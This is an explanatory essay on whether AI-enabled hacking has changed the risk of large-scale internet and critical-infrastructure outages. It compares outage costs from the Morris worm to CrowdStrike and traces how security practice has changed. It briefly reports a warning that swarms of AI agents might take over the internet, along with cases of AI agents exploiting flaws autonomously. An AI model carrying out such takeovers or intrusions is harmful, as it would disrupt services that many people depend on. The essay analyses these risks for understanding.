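# Has AI-enabled hacking changed the risk of large outages of the internet and critical services?

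## What is a large-scale outage, and what would a change in kind mean?

A large-scale outage is the loss of a service that many people or firms depend on, across many organisations at once, for hours or longer. Faulty updates and failing equipment cause such outages, and attackers who break into computers can too. In 2026 AI systems became able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. By the end of that year, people disagreed about whether this had turned large-scale outages into a new kind of risk.

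In November 2026, failures interrupted services at Microsoft 365, United and Delta Airlines, Marriott and the US National Security Agency, among others, apparently because of hurried software repairs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet. Security professionals called the idea "far-fetched" or close to impossible, Sabin reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026).

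Officials have mostly been alarmed. *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand put the timeline at months rather than years. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*). On 5 December Britain's spy chief told the world to prepare for what Associated Press called "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" in *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). By contrast, the experts Johnson interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think that familiar security measures can largely control the danger.

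Some of this disagreement comes from people discussing different events, such as an attack on a power company, a day without online banking or the capture of the whole internet. A person can expect the first and dismiss the last.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. For example, a program may be meant to share files from only one folder. If it accepts a file name that includes the instruction "go up one folder", a stranger can request the password file stored elsewhere on the same machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. In this example, it is the altered file name.

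According to Amazon, AI agents found a flaw of this type in medical imaging software in 11 minutes, then used it to take full control of university servers (IBTimes UK, *Root Access in 11 Minutes*, 2026). The flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about and so have no fix for. The usual fix is a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. For the file program, a patch might be one line of code that refuses any name leading outside the folder.

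An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix that many users have not yet installed. A clinic that puts off last month's update is exposed to n-days, and attackers can learn about the flaws from the public notice. Old equipment is more exposed, since its maker may no longer issue patches. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects hackers to use AI at scale against known flaws in old technology by 2028.

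A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human action. Sabin reports that researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without their clicking on anything. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. For example, a hundred thousand home cameras could all send requests to one website until it stops responding. An operator can build a botnet with a worm or by hijacking devices one at a time.

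Operational technology is the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines. Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, broke uranium centrifuges in Iran by interfering with their controllers. Such damage outlasts the intrusion because restoring a backup does not repair a broken machine.

A shared point of failure is a product or provider that so many organisations use that its failure stops them all at once. In 2024 a cybersecurity firm caused such a failure without any attack when it sent its customers a faulty software update, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world (Ortutay, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026).

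### Outages, thefts and catastrophes

Fraud, espionage and data theft take money or secrets but leave services running, so they are not outages. In October 2026, for example, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) likewise separates the November leak of JPMorgan Chase customer data from the bank outages of the same weeks. Ransomware, in which criminals scramble a victim's files and demand payment to restore them, is a borderline case. It is extortion, but the victim often cannot work until the files are restored, and if the victim supplies many others, the attack can become a large-scale outage.

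This distinction affects how to read statistics and news reports, because thefts might reach a record in a year with no large-scale outage, and there might be few attacks in a month full of outages. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) describes the disruptions of mid-November as a mix of cyber incidents, software bugs and maintenance failures, with no identified common campaign behind them.

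A large-scale outage also need not be a catastrophe. In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025), Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, describes the complete failure of Britain's air traffic control system in August 2023. It caused mass cancellations, but every plane in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. In 2017, two attacks, WannaCry from North Korea and NotPetya from Russia, did more than $10 billion of harm within six weeks and disrupted critical services in many countries, but Martin does not consider the damage truly catastrophic. Attacks therefore caused large-scale outages well before the present AI systems existed. The open question is whether AI makes such outages more frequent, much larger, or possible for people who could not have caused them before.

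### Five parts of the risk

People who argue about "the risk" of an outage are often arguing about different quantities. It helps to split the expected yearly loss into five, which multiply together:

loss per year = attempts × share that succeed × organisations that fail together × hours to repair × cost per organisation per hour

The values below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

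| Part | Example value | What moves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often attackers try | 1,000 attempts a year | Skill, tools, computing power, motive |
| How often they succeed | 1 in 500 | Unpatched flaws, quality of protection |
| How many organisations fail together | 300 | Shared points of failure |
| How long repair takes | 10 hours | Backups, staff, physical damage |
| What an hour of failure costs | $20,000 per organisation | How much people can still do by hand |

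If two attacks a year succeed and each causes an average loss of $60 million, the annual loss is $120 million. If AI then raises the number of attempts tenfold while better protection cuts the success rate to a fifth of its previous level, the annual loss doubles, assuming the average loss per successful attack stays the same. Both camps could cite true facts, because attempts would have risen sharply and defences would have improved greatly.

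The average can also mislead. If the two yearly outages were replaced by a single one every fifty years that stopped 30,000 organisations, the average loss would still be $120 million a year, but the full $6 billion would be lost at once. Large-scale outages are mainly a matter of the middle term, the number of organisations that fail together, and a count of ordinary break-ins reveals little about it. In Sabin's account, Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify points out that the internet runs across disparate networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to picture. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security firm, says that compromising a few widely used software providers would have global impact, which implies that agents need not take over everything. Both can be right, because variety protects the internet as a whole but does little for the customers of one supplier.

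The five parts also affect one another. When many organisations fail together, they compete for the same repair crews, so the outages last longer. Emerson Brooking, a security policy expert quoted by Skinner, expects that if recovery went slowly, responders would shut down further systems as a precaution, which would add to the number of services lost. Electricity is the worst case. William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Skinner that customers cut off by a successful attack on part of the grid could wait days or weeks for a fix. Even a hospital given priority for power might be unable to function if its water and sewage systems were still down, according to a 2018 US federal study that Skinner describes. The study's contributors admitted that nobody understood these dependencies well, which is a reason for caution about any precise estimate of a very large outage.

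The harm an hour of outage causes depends on choices that have little to do with hacking. Martin argues that three decades of digital insecurity have brought so few deaths partly because societies have mostly not handed human safety entirely to computers. Trains, for example, should stop when signals fail. Martin's exception is healthcare, where a network failure can delay life-saving operations.

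### Two meanings of a change in kind

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper. They disagree about whether the change is one of degree or of kind, and they use "change in kind" (or "step change", or "qualitative change") in two senses that require different evidence.

In one sense, a change in kind is a jump in ability above its earlier trend. Suppose the longest attack an AI system could carry out alone had been doubling in length every six months. A new model that doubled it again on schedule would only continue the trend, but one that made it eight times longer all at once would be a jump. Researchers need to measure the same ability repeatedly over several years, often enough to tell a real jump from ordinary scatter.

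In the other sense, a smooth trend crosses a threshold and removes the factor that had limited large attacks. Here is a simple case, again with invented numbers. A certain attack costs $10 million in skilled labour, and a hundred groups would like to carry it out, each with $100,000 to spend. Now let the cost halve every year. After six years it has fallen to about $156,000 and still none of them can afford it. After seven it is about $78,000 and all hundred can. Nothing on the cost curve marks the seventh year as special, but the number of possible attackers goes from zero to a hundred. An observer who had kept careful records through the quiet years would have predicted another quiet one. This is why past frequencies stop being a guide once a limit has gone. (Real groups have budgets of all sizes, so the cliff would be more of a steep slope.)

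A change in kind of this second type can therefore occur without any jump in ability, so showing that a new model fits the old trend exactly does not rule it out. Conversely, a model might be far better at finding flaws than the trend predicted and still change little, if a shortage of flaws was never what held attackers back.

Martin argued in 2025 that attackers had been held back partly because few could do the work. Sophisticated operations such as Stuxnet took years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck, so only serious actors could mount them, and those actors were also the most likely to weigh the consequences. The United States believes that China could attack American critical infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious escalation. Martin doubts that newer actors would make the same calculation, and mentions nihilistic terrorist groups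 that have long wanted such powers. If skill stops being scarce, more attackers will be capable of these operations, and they will be less restrained on average. Martin thought AI was already weakening this limit, though he stressed that it "does not create magical new weapons".

After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, British ministers similarly told firms in an open letter that such systems could do work that "previously required rare expertise", according to Quinn in *UK Ministers Sound Alarm Over "Superhacker" AIs*. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, forecasts AI systems that run entire cyberattacks without human involvement, which is a more demanding threshold. The number of human attackers would then no longer limit the number of attacks.

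Horne took a calmer view in an April 2026 interview, saying that new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities" (Manthorpe, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, 2026). That is a fair point about technique, but it doesn't settle either question. Old techniques could be enough to cross a threshold if many more people could use them, just as a cheap, foolproof lock pick would matter to householders even if it opened only locks that burglars could already open.

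A better objection to the threshold argument is that skill may have been only the lowest of several limits on attacks. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet runs on other people's devices at little cost, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Companies that sell access to models can watch for abuse and cut it off, and attackers who run open-source models must find the computing power themselves. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise says the medium-term effect depends on who has the most advanced tools, on computing power and on economic incentives. If the next limit is only slightly higher than the old one, attacks become somewhat more common and then level off. The threshold argument holds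 only if scarcity of skill was the limit that mattered and the next limit is much higher.

That leaves three claims to test. The first is that more organisations now fail together and each hour of failure costs more than it did in the early days of networks. The second is that defences have improved, which would lower the share of attacks that succeed and shorten repairs. The third is that AI has removed a limit on attackers.

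## What did network outages cost in the 1980s, and what do they cost now?

Engineers, auditors and reporters left detailed accounts of the early network outages, which make it possible to compare the cost of a failure then and now. They recorded the causes much better than the costs, but the difference in cost between the 1980s and the 2020s is so large that even considerable errors in the estimates would not erase it.

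### Four early failures

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, the US research network from which the internet grew, became unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traced the collapse to a hardware fault that scrambled one routine message. The computers that relayed traffic regularly sent one another messages showing which of their lines were working. These messages were numbered from 0 to 63, then from 0 again. A computer treated a message as newer than the last one if its number was up to 32 steps ahead in this cycle. A failing machine apparently dropped bits from one message's number, so that 44 (101100 in binary) also went out as 40 (101000) and as 8 (001000). Under the rule, 44 was newer than 40, 40 was newer than 8, and 8 was newer than 44. Every computer therefore kept accepting the three copies in turn and passing them to its neighbours,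 until it had almost no capacity left for real traffic.

The engineers could stop this by telling the computers to ignore messages from the faulty machine, but they had to send that instruction over the network itself, where a job that normally took minutes could now take three or four hours. Rosen reported no damage apart from the outage and did not estimate its cost. The users, who were researchers and military staff, lost a few hours.

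The Morris worm, eight years later, caused the first internet outage whose total cost anyone tried to estimate. Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes four ways the worm spread. The worm used a debugging feature of the mail program sendmail that let strangers send in programs to run, and a flaw in fingerd, a program that gave out users' names and telephone extensions. It also tried likely passwords, and once on a machine, it moved to any neighbouring machine that accepted logins from there without a password. It kept copying itself until the computers became extremely slow. Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them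 off from the people working out the repair. Most sites had removed the worm by the evening of 4 November.

Newspapers reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the 60,000 or so then on the internet, and MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* still gave the 10% figure in 2026. That figure is weakly supported. According to GAO, it reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that it had infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and caused losses of between $100,000 and $10 million.

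The bottom of that range looks too low, since the estimated losses at two sites together exceeded it. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its loss at $72,500, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated $100,000. Nearly all of this was staff time, since the worm destroyed no files.

Telephone failures in the same years cost far more. On 8 May 1988, a fire broke out in an unstaffed telephone exchange in Hinsdale, a suburb of Chicago. *Economic Consequences of the Hinsdale, Illinois Bell Fire of May 8, 1988* (Wiggins, 1989) reports that a contractor had allegedly damaged a power cable two months earlier and repaired it with electrical tape. The fire alarm rang 197 miles away, where an employee assumed that strong winds had caused a power cut. A supervisor then tried to call the fire department but could not get through because the fire had burned the lines.

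The flames covered only 30 by 40 feet, but 38,000 customers lost all service, including more than 3,500 businesses, and another 475,000 had limited service. Full repair took about a month. Chicago's O'Hare airport lost a data link to its air traffic computers and cancelled a fifth of its 2,300 flights the next day. More than 300 cash machines were out of service for up to two weeks. A national network of florists could not send orders by wire on Mother's Day. Wiggins estimated that local businesses lost about $278 million.

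On 15 January 1990, a fault in one New York switch spread through AT&T's long-distance telephone network within minutes. The switch had briefly reset itself, a normal precaution, and when it came back it sent another switch two messages less than ten milliseconds apart (Burke, 1995, *All Circuits are Busy Now*). A programming error caused the receiving switch to overwrite some of its own data, detect the damage and reset as well. When that switch came back, it sent out the same closely spaced messages, which knocked out others. The fault could spread across the network because AT&T had loaded the same new software into all 114 of its switches the month before, according to a report in the trade magazine *Telephony*, relayed by Neumann (1990) in *Cause of AT&T network failure*.

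The failure lasted nine hours. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that 83 million of the 148 million calls customers dialled that day went through. Businesses told Sims they had missed tens of millions of dollars in sales. Burke reports that AT&T itself also lost more than $60 million in unconnected calls, but this figure comes from a student paper and deserves caution. The harm would have been greater on a normal working day, because the failure fell on a public holiday when banks, government offices and many firms were closed, as the New York Times noted in *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*.

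In 1988, a worm that spread across the whole internet cost at most about $10 million, and a fire in one suburban telephone exchange cost nearly thirty times as much. The economy depended more on telephones than on the internet. The internet had perhaps half a million users, who exchanged email, moved files and borrowed time on supercomputers. The Hinsdale exchange handled 3.5 million calls a day, including calls to book flights, trade shares, authorise card payments and order dinner.

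Telephone companies had already built shared points of failure. Wiggins noted that they were moving to fewer networks and bigger switches, because a glass fibre could carry at least 8,000 calls and a pair of copper wires only 24. This saved money but made more customers depend on each building. Spare capacity was expensive, and the Los Angeles Times' *Crisis Leaves Callers on Hold* reported an Illinois Bell spokesman as saying that customers probably would not want to pay for a complete backup.

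### From the worms to CrowdStrike

Large losses from the internet itself began with the worms of 1999 to 2004, including Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, SoBig and MyDoom. Jason Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, estimates that they caused more than $250 billion in damage in 2025 dollars. In January 2003, SQL Slammer flooded networks with traffic, and although it carried no destructive instructions, it led one investment bank to cut itself off from the internet for a week. Healey, now at Columbia University, was on the bank's security team and later added up the bank's losses, which came to millions of dollars and were comparable to the worldwide loss from the Morris worm.

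He takes that figure from Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent who built the first public list of such losses. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that each struck many victims and cost at least $800 million in today's money. The 14 events from 1998 to 2004 cost $293 billion, or 82% of the total.

Johansmeyer acknowledges that the worm totals are unreliable. Many of the 93 estimates he collected come from lists of the "worst viruses ever" that companies publish to attract readers and that seem to copy one another. Four worms (SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen) account for about $204 billion of the $293 billion. For all four, he chose figures equal or close to those of one security firm, Mi2g, which did not explain its method and which critics accused of spreading fear.

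The conversion to 2025 dollars inflates the total further. It almost doubles the 2003 figures, although US consumer prices rose by only about 75% from 2003 to 2025. Using official price data would bring the total down from $293 billion to nearer $260 billion, a small correction compared with the doubt about Mi2g.

A better-known case is NotPetya, the Russian attack of June 2017, which spread from Ukrainian tax software to at least 65 countries. The White House put the damage at $10 billion, a figure that is still widely cited. The research organisation RAND gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. Another of the five estimates in Johansmeyer's list, $8 billion, was an off-the-cuff remark he made at an insurance workshop. The US government called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* disputes this.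 In Johansmeyer's newer list, its inflation-adjusted cost is $13 billion, slightly below the average for the 24 events.

One of the biggest recent failures involved no attacker. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled millions of Windows machines and grounded flights. CrowdStrike's software runs with deep access on the computers it protects. Parametrix, a company that models losses for insurers, estimated that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) $5.4 billion. Johansmeyer prefers a figure of $1.7 billion, based on work by a rival modeller, Cyence.

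In October 2025 a system error at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted service for more than 1,000 companies and millions of users, according to Allianz's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The insurer calls this a near miss for a global internet outage. About 47% of the risk specialists it surveyed regard such an outage as one of the most plausible extreme shocks to business in the next five years.

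On Johansmeyer's numbers, losses fell sharply after 2008. No event since 2009 has reached the average for the whole list, and the three he counts in 2024 total little more than $4 billion. The drop is probably partly real, since software makers reformed their practices after the worms, but a change in what people count also explains part of it. Mi2g and others tried to total the worms' damage worldwide. For the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, Johansmeyer uses $1.6 billion, the amount its owner, UnitedHealth, expected to lose. That figure leaves out the losses of clinics and pharmacies that went unpaid for weeks.

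His definition also leaves out attacks on a single company, however large. In 2025 ransomware halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and affected more than 5,000 organisations among its suppliers and dealers. Allianz cites an estimated cost of up to £2.1 billion, or about $2.8 billion, which is more than Johansmeyer's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. 2025 therefore has either no qualifying event or a costly one, depending on whether the attack is counted as having one victim or several thousand.

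Even the highest totals for cyber events are modest beside the damage from storms and earthquakes. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compares about $350 billion for all cyber events since 1998 with $635.8 billion for the natural disasters of 2024 alone. Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* puts the same disasters at $320 billion. Estimates of hurricane damage can still differ by a factor of two, though people have been making them for much longer than estimates of damage from computer worms. Johansmeyer has an interest in the comparison, since he works in insurance and argues that exaggerated fears keep capital out of the cyber insurance market, but the size of the gap does not depend on that interest.

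### Where the sums come from

The Hinsdale study is useful because Wiggins published the arithmetic. One calculation started from an Illinois legislator's guess that businesses had lost $150 million in the first fifteen days, or $15 million per working day. It applied that rate to fourteen working days and half that rate to six more, after the first part of a new exchange opened, for a total of $255 million.

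In a separate calculation, Wiggins took a year's national sales in the trades that rely on telephones, scaled them down to Chicago's share of the population and to one of its five main exchanges, and counted fifteen days of complete outage. If the affected firms lost 22.5% of their sales in that time, the loss was $236 million.

Wiggins also estimated lost revenue from what firms spent on coping, such as on mobile phones, couriers and temporary offices. A survey of 112 businesses found $958,000 of such spending, which scales up to about $30 million for 3,500 businesses. The nine firms for which Wiggins had both figures spent about $12 on coping for every $100 of revenue they lost, which implies $254 million in lost revenue across the 3,500. Adding the $30 million to each of the three estimates of lost revenue gives totals of $285 million, $266 million and $284 million.

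The totals agree this closely partly by luck. The 22.5% came from grading 21 written comments on a scale from "small" to "total" loss and assuming that firms that wrote nothing had lost less. If the true share had been 10%, that method would have produced about $135 million instead of $266 million. Three firms accounted for more than 90% of the lost revenue used to calculate the ratio of 12 to 100. Every total also includes the same $30 million from the same survey. The study is still one of the more careful ones, and most of the estimates for the worms include no arithmetic to check.

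The Morris worm stopped research, not sales, so its cost was mainly staff time, measured as hours multiplied by pay. A single laboratory could work this out by asking its employees, but nobody knew how many machines the worm had infected across the internet or how long each had taken to clean. Dividing the Harvard researcher's lowest loss estimate by the lowest count of infected machines, and the highest by the highest, gives a cost per machine of $100 to about $3,300.

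Insurance modellers work out which companies depend on a provider's product, estimate what each earns in an hour, and multiply by the length of the outage. They can then compare the result with what insurers expect to pay. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. Johansmeyer rejected Parametrix's total loss estimate largely because it conflicted with the insurance industry's estimates of the payouts.

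The result of this check depends heavily on the insured share of losses, which is uncertain. A $500 million insurance payout would imply $5 billion in damage if insurers covered 10% of losses, but about $1.7 billion if they covered 30%. Disagreement over this percentage alone can therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between Parametrix and Cyence.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, about ten times the total for everything on Johansmeyer's list. It may be sensible for an insurer to plan for such an attack, but the scenario is not evidence of what outages have cost, because the attack has never happened.

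A more basic problem is that not all delayed business is lost. Wiggins points out that a customer who cannot telephone a firm has four choices: reach it some other way, wait, go to a competitor, or give up. Only the last is a loss to the whole trade. Suppose a shop that normally sells $100,000 of goods a day cannot take payments for one day. Half of its customers come back the next morning, 30% buy from a rival, and 20% never make the purchase. The shop has lost $50,000 in sales and the economy $20,000. A modeller who multiplied the length of the outage by normal sales would report a loss of $100,000.

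The count of failed calls in the AT&T outage probably includes a good deal of this double counting. People dialled 148 million calls that day, well above the usual daily volume, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) put at about 80 million and Burke at more than 115 million. Many of the 65 million failed calls must have been repeat attempts by the same people. Callers could also have reached AT&T's competitors by dialling a special code, although AT&T's operators at first refused to tell them so.

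Outages also benefit some firms. After the Hinsdale fire, one mobile telephone company had the best sales week in its history, and express mail in the area rose from 2,500 items a day to almost 10,000. A full estimate of an outage's cost would subtract these gains, but few published estimates do.

Some sales lost during an outage, such as Mother's Day flowers or seats on that day's flights, cannot be made up later. Other losses grow faster as an outage continues. A factory with two days of parts in stock loses little on the first day of a supplier's outage and a great deal on the third, so doubling the length of an outage can more than double the damage. The formula in the previous section simplifies this by assuming that every hour costs the same. Outages also cause harm that is not measured in money. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes how WannaCry locked doctors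 and nurses of Britain's National Health Service out of their computers in May 2017. The $4 billion usually given as the cost of that attack reflects little of the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

### Outages as a share of the economy

A dollar in 1988 bought more than a dollar does now, and the economy was much smaller. Dividing each loss by the country's output in the same year deals with both problems. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gross domestic product was about $5.24 trillion in 1988 and about $29.3 trillion in 2024. For the Morris worm, at the top of its range:

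$10 million ÷ $5.24 trillion = 0.00019%

For the CrowdStrike failure, at Parametrix's figure:

$5.4 billion ÷ $29.3 trillion = 0.018%

The share rose by a factor of just under one hundred.

Every pairing of the published estimates makes the CrowdStrike outage more expensive than the Morris worm, but both losses are too uncertain for the exact multiple to mean much. The increase is about thirtyfold with Johansmeyer's figure of $1.7 billion for CrowdStrike, and eighteenfold with the lowest figure he lists, $1 billion. It is more than five thousandfold if the Morris worm cost only what the two government laboratories reported.

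The figures also differ in scope. Parametrix counted only the largest American companies, so its figure leaves out small firms, public hospitals and most of the rest of the world. But lost sales overstate lost output, because a wholesaler's sale and a shop's sale of the same shirt both count as revenue. US business receipts in 1984 were $7.8 trillion in Wiggins's table, nearly twice that year's gross domestic product. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the sizes of the losses, but they don't measure how much the economy shrank.

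Other outages make the comparison less clear. The table uses estimates from GAO, Wiggins, Johansmeyer and Parametrix, not adjusted for inflation. The losses from SoBig and NotPetya were worldwide, and the table compares them with US output only to put the losses on a common scale.

| Outage | Estimated loss | Compared with US output that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Up to $10 million | 0.0002% |
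| Hinsdale fire, 1988 | $278 million | 0.005% |
| SoBig worm, 2003 | $37 billion | 0.3% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 0.05% |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion | 0.006% to 0.02% |

As a share of output, the CrowdStrike outage cost about one to three and a half times as much as the Hinsdale fire. Much of the hundredfold rise since the Morris worm therefore reflects ordinary business moving from telephone lines to the internet, rather than a wholly new dependence on networks. But these totals understate the rise in cost per hour, because the Hinsdale losses built up over a month, whereas most of CrowdStrike's victims were working again within days.

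If Mi2g's estimate for SoBig is right, that single worm cost far more in 2003, relative to the economy, than any outage in the 2020s. Even if the estimate was ten times too high, SoBig cost about 0.03% of the economy, which is more than the CrowdStrike outage did. Either way, most of the increase in the relative cost of outages since 1988 had happened by 2003. By then, companies had connected their offices, tills and warehouses to the internet, and no AI system could yet write an exploit.

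The higher cost of outages therefore doesn't show that AI has made them more likely, because it doesn't measure how often attackers try or succeed. The CrowdStrike and AWS failures were accidents, so they are poor evidence about attackers. Higher costs do encourage attacks indirectly, because a company that loses more with every hour of downtime will pay a larger ransom, which attracts more criminals. But that incentive also existed before AI systems could do much hacking.

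Because large outages now cost more, the same increase in their likelihood adds more to the expected loss. If the yearly chance of an outage the size of the Morris worm had doubled from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, the expected loss would have risen by $500,000 a year. For an outage the size of CrowdStrike, the same doubling would add $270 million a year, based on Parametrix's figure.

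## How has security practice changed since 1988?

Large outages cost far more than they did in 1988, so it matters a lot whether defenders have made them rarer. Security practice has changed almost completely since then, and most of the changes were responses to particular attacks.

### The internet of 1988

In 1988, a user of a research computer could list other machines whose users could log in without a password, which helped the Morris worm spread. Passwords were also often easy to guess. GAO cited a study of more than 100 password files in which up to 30% of the passwords could be guessed from the account name and a couple of variations on it. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, recalls that computers running Unix, the most common operating system on the internet, routinely shipped with many network services switched on and given nearly full control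 of the machine.

In 1988, no organisation was responsible for the security of the internet as a whole. The people who managed its computers were often researchers doing the job part-time, and when the worm struck, they did not know whom to tell. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) describes how news of the repairs spread through an "old boy network" of Unix experts, who emailed and telephoned people they knew.

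Computer makers had no quick way to send out a patch. One large manufacturer told GAO that it sold three or four types of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single flaw could require about a dozen patches. Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars, and the company didn't always know who its users were, because contractors had resold some of the machines. Some makers held patches until their next software release, which could take six to nine months.

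Intruders exploited these delays within weeks of the worm. In October 1988 the University of California at Berkeley, which distributed its own version of Unix, had sent out a patch for a flaw in a file transfer program. In November and December, intruders used that flaw to enter computers at the Mitre Corporation and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. Mitre had patched many of its machines but not the one the intruders found, and the maker of some of Livermore's computers had not yet released a fix. GAO described a race between intruders and system managers, since publishing a fix also shows where the flaw is.

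### Emergency teams and safer software

The US defence research agency DARPA set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) about two weeks after the Morris worm and announced it in December (DARPA, 1988). CERT had five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call, with no power to make anyone follow its advice. It could do little to stop a break-in, but it gave victims one place to report an attack and get a reliable fix, which shortens an outage. Governments and companies elsewhere later copied the model.

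CERT also collected reports of flaws, and over the following years researchers and software makers settled on rules for handling them. The person who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, then publishes the details once a patch is ready or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. The secrecy denies attackers a head start, and the deadline discourages the maker from delaying a fix. Many companies have since added bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, so they can earn money without selling their discoveries to criminals.

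These rules helped with flaws that someone had already found, but programmers were still writing new ones. In January 2002, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to "choose security" when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*. In the last week of that month, about four people trained 8,500 employees to write secure code, according to CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. From 1 February the Windows staff worked only on security. This lasted two months, and the wider effort had cost more than $100 million by July, according to Olavsrud (2002), *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*.

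*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process that came out of this effort. Before writing code, a team listed what an attacker might want from the program and every route by which outside data could reach it. The team switched off features that few people needed, so that a flaw in one of them would expose fewer customers. It also used fuzzing, an automated test that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs, such as a million slightly damaged pictures for an image viewer. Each crash points to an input that the program handles badly, and an attacker could use some of those flaws to break in.

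The early results were good. In two years, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for the web server in Windows Server 2003, and it concerned a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard worked for Microsoft and had an incentive to present the project favorably, but they warned that the samples were small.

Improvements in new software did not protect the copies of Windows already in use. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched only a month earlier, and within days the company decided to change the default firewall settings in Windows XP (Bekker 2003, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*). That October it announced that it would release patches monthly, because customers had complained that they could not plan for unpredictable releases (eWeek, *From Melissa to Zotob*).

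The larger change came in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a free update for Windows XP. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) lists its main protections, including a firewall that was on in almost all configurations. A worm such as Blaster works by sending a message to a flawed service that is waiting for connections on another computer. The firewall discards unsolicited messages, so the worm cannot reach the flaw even though it is still there.

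Service Pack 2 also pushed people towards automatic updates, which shorten the time an n-day stays useful to attackers. Microsoft had planned to switch them on for everyone, but this turned out to be illegal in some countries, so users had to choose "on" or "off" (eWeek).

Another protection in Service Pack 2 dealt with buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Suppose a program sets aside space for 100 characters and copies in 300 without checking. The extra 200 overwrite whatever is stored next in memory, and an attacker can use them to plant instructions and make the computer run them. Service Pack 2 marked some areas of memory as holding only data, which prevented computers with suitable hardware from running anything stored there. Microsoft acknowledged that many people would never apply updates, and meant such measures to make Windows harder to attack "even if the latest updates are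 not applied".

### Why the big worms stopped

In *The End of the Worm Era*, Seltzer (2006) called Sasser, which spread in spring 2004, the last of the great network worms. He attributed much of the change to Service Pack 2 and the rest to cheap home routers. A router lets several devices share one internet address. When an unexpected message arrives, the router usually has no instruction about which device should receive it, so it drops the message. Steven Bellovin, a network security researcher, gave similar reasons in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*.

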